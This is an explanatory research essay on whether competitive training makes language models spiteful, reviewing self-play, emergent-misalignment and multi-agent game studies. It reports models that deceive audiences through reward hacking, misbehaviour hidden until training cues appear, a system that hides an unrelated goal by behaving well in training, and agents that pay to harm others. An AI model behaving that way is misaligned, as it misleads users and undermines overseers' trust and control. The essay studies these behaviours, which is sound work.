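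One objection to reducing spite is that it would make a system easier to exploit. In the bargaining example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0 would let an informed opponent offer 3.1 points instead of 4.4. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents may not know how a system's preferences came about or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect the remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, in which case people would have less reason to protect it from bad deals. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

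They are less sure that developers can reduce it at all. If a system's final goals develop from tendencies it acquires early in training, developers would have to predict which tendencies a training scheme produces and what goals those tendencies become. If the early stages have no lasting effect, a less adversarial training objective might still help, but only if the system comes to value something like that objective. It might instead acquire an unrelated goal and behave well during training to protect it.

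Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its attention from measuring traits such as spitefulness to finding out how they emerge. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats a language model's character as a recombination of personas, bundles of traits that occur together in the text the model learned from. If that is right, rewarding a model for competing ruthlessly could also strengthen other traits that ruthless characters tend to have, even though nobody trained for them.

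### Language models that play zero-sum games

Developers have begun to train language models on zero-sum games, mostly to improve their reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had each model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The rewards were zero-sum (λ = 1). These are the models' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

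| Model | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The last two models, which had already been through training in following instructions or in reasoning, gained much less than the others.

Some ways of thinking carried over from the games to mathematics more than others. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its solutions.

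So competitive training can change what a model does in tasks unrelated to competition. But a model could get better at mathematics whether or not it had become spiteful, and the paper's main text reports no test of whether the models became less willing to cooperate. It leaves cooperative games to future work.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *MARSHAL*. They trained a model only on tic-tac-toe, and it also improved at Mini Hanabi, a small version of a cooperative card game in which both players earn a point for each card that either plays correctly. Competitive training therefore didn't prevent this model from getting better at cooperating.

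The result is little evidence of the model's willingness to cooperate, because a Hanabi player can't hurt its partner without hurting itself just as much. With a shared score, the formula becomes (1 − λ) × score, so even a spiteful agent with λ = 0.9 should play as well as it can. The model was also playing with a copy of itself. A better test would give it a different partner and let it gain, or at least lose very little, by letting that partner down.

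One reason to run that test is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. In the best-known case, described in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The paper also reports that some attempts to fix the problem only hide it, so that the model answers ordinary questions well but misbehaves when a question contains cues from its training.

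*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If the effects of competitive training spread in the same way, a model might be pleasant in conversation but hostile in anything that resembled a game. The comparison may not hold, though, because the paper's models learned from harmful examples, unlike a model trained to win at tic-tac-toe.

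### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) show harm from competitive training. They had two small language models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the message they preferred.

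El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message, and in a second version of the method also on the audience's reasons. The table gives the results of the second version. The win rate comes from contests with the original model, and the last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged that a message contained the harm in question:

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Harm | Before | After |
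|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used populist language more often in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts. They did all this despite instructions to stay truthful.

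The apparent size of the effect depends on how one reports it. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but this was an increase of about 3 posts in every 100, and in Llama's posts it fell. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

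The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The people harmed here are customers, voters and readers. A model could hurt a rival only by writing a more attractive message, and both messages promoted the same product or candidate. A campaign statement that attacked the "radical progressive left" was aimed at the candidate's political opponents, not the competing text. The experiment therefore shows reward hacking, with the audience's choice as the proxy reward, and provides no evidence of spite.

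El and Zou's study doesn't isolate competition as the cause of the deception either. They didn't test a model trained to get high ratings from the same audience with no rival message. Such a model might deceive just as much.

Competition can also lead models to behave badly without any further training. Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between language models that ran competing vending businesses in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Misalignment was associated with scarcity and with how the other party behaved, which suggests that the cause was not a fixed wish to see others fail.

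### Rewarding others' success

A designer who fears that competition makes agents spiteful can reward an agent when others do well. Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. In the reward formula, a positive λ corresponds to a competitive orientation, zero to an individualistic one and a negative λ to a prosocial one. The Agar.io agents that shared their rewards fully are an example of prosocial agents.

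Liao et al. (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tried a similar range with language models, training them on a negotiation game scored as fully cooperative, strictly competitive or something in between. After training, the models scored 14 to 17 times higher in self-play. With human partners and opponents, they scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than the original models. Self-play can therefore teach a model to negotiate even when the reward isn't zero-sum.

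A prosocial reward hurts an agent when others don't reciprocate. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point so that another agent gains 3. At λ = −0.5, each gift is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to the giver, so it always gives. Two such agents each gain 2 points per round. Against an agent that never gives, the prosocial one loses 1 point per round while the other gains 3.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same danger, that rational agents will exploit one that cooperates unconditionally. It aims to train agents that cooperate with others but stop when they see evidence that the other side won't. Such an agent withholds help to protect itself, so it can look hostile to an observer who doesn't know what happened earlier.

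Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of training game also affects a model's skills. They tested their trained models on mathematics and science questions in two systems, one where copies of a model argue against each other and one where they collaborate. Models trained on competitive games did well in the arguing system, where the tic-tac-toe model averaged 75.0% and the original model 72.5%. The model trained on Hanabi, a game in which players share a reward, did well in the collaborating system. Training only on shared rewards might therefore leave a model less able to argue. The experiment doesn't show how much a cooperative model would lose to an opponent trying to exploit it.

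### What would count as evidence of spite?

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, ran the closest thing to a test of spite in language models. They gave eight models a choice between options that awarded points to the model and to a peer. In one version, the options work as a measure of λ, because a different choice is best at each level of concern with the peer's success:

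| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Above 0.75 |

In this version, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that caused the peer heavy losses, even when it lost out too, while Mistral Small consistently cooperated. In another version, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to reduce its opponent's score after an aggressive move.

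These choices don't distinguish a wish to harm from a wish to win. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation and told the model whether it was ahead or behind, so it could reasonably conclude that the lead was what mattered. The measure of harm is also crude. In one version, two models always chose a moderate option and explained that both sides would gain, yet they scored 0.42 out of 1 for reducing the peer's points. Because the researchers tested existing models, the differences can't show what competitive training does.

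Asking models whether they want others to fail would not settle the question. The same researchers had models rate statements about envy and warn that a model may give socially desirable answers or report feelings it doesn't have. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' stated preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave but not how well they performed tasks for the parties they preferred.

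Defensive behaviour is weak evidence that a system wants others to fail, because self-interest or the designer's instructions can explain it. A network defender that blocks an intruder frustrates the intruder's aims, but it has no reason to continue once the intruder has gone. Punishment is harder to interpret. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model that has given its partner 50 points learns that the partner gave nothing back. It can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. An agent that does this may be trying to deter such behaviour or following a rule about fairness. If it punishes where nobody could learn from the punishment, it might be vengeful, which Macé and colleagues count as a form of spite, or misapplying a useful rule.

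The money-burning game removes the provocation. In the version reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants could spend their own tokens to destroy someone else's, 5 for each token spent, and were told that nobody would gain from this. An agent should burn tokens only if its λ is above 0.2. Researchers could estimate λ as a preference by varying how many tokens each spent token destroys. However, the experiment tested whether people would punish others for getting answers from a language model, so participants had a motive besides malice.

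A model may also harm others without provocation because it has misunderstood the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models could pay to punish members of a group that shared a common fund. They tended to punish those who had contributed most. The models with the strongest tendency did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them. The paper describes this apparently spiteful behaviour as a reflex aimed at the most conspicuous player.

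Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on competition and then tests it for spite. Such an experiment would have to exclude several other explanations:

| Other explanation for the harm | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The model was like this before training | Test copies of one model before and after training |
| Any training on games has this effect | Train another copy on the same games with shared rewards |
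| The model thinks its lead counts | State that only its own points matter |
| The model wants to deter or punish | Use a single round with an anonymous stranger who has done nothing |
| The model is repeating a learned move | Change the means of harm and the look of the game |
| The model has misunderstood the rules | Ask it to predict the result of each choice |

The before-and-after comparison matters because models differ so much to begin with. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that they were much more alike in competition than in cooperation. Wording also affects cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect".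 When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the models played a noisy mixture of both.

If the copy trained on contests still gave up more than the others to harm a stranger, and found new ways to do so when researchers blocked the old ones, a preference for harming others would become the most plausible explanation. Researchers could then look for further evidence inside the network. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect motives in a language model's internal activity as it judged a whistleblower. When the model was told that he wanted to harm a colleague, the probe reading for intent to harm rose sharply.

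That probe detects a motive that the model attributes to someone else. A similar probe could show whether a model represents harm to its rival while choosing a move, but a model trying to avoid that harm would also have to represent it. To tell whether the model was seeking the harm or avoiding it, researchers would need to weaken that internal signal and see whether the model stopped accepting losses to hurt the rival or did so more often.
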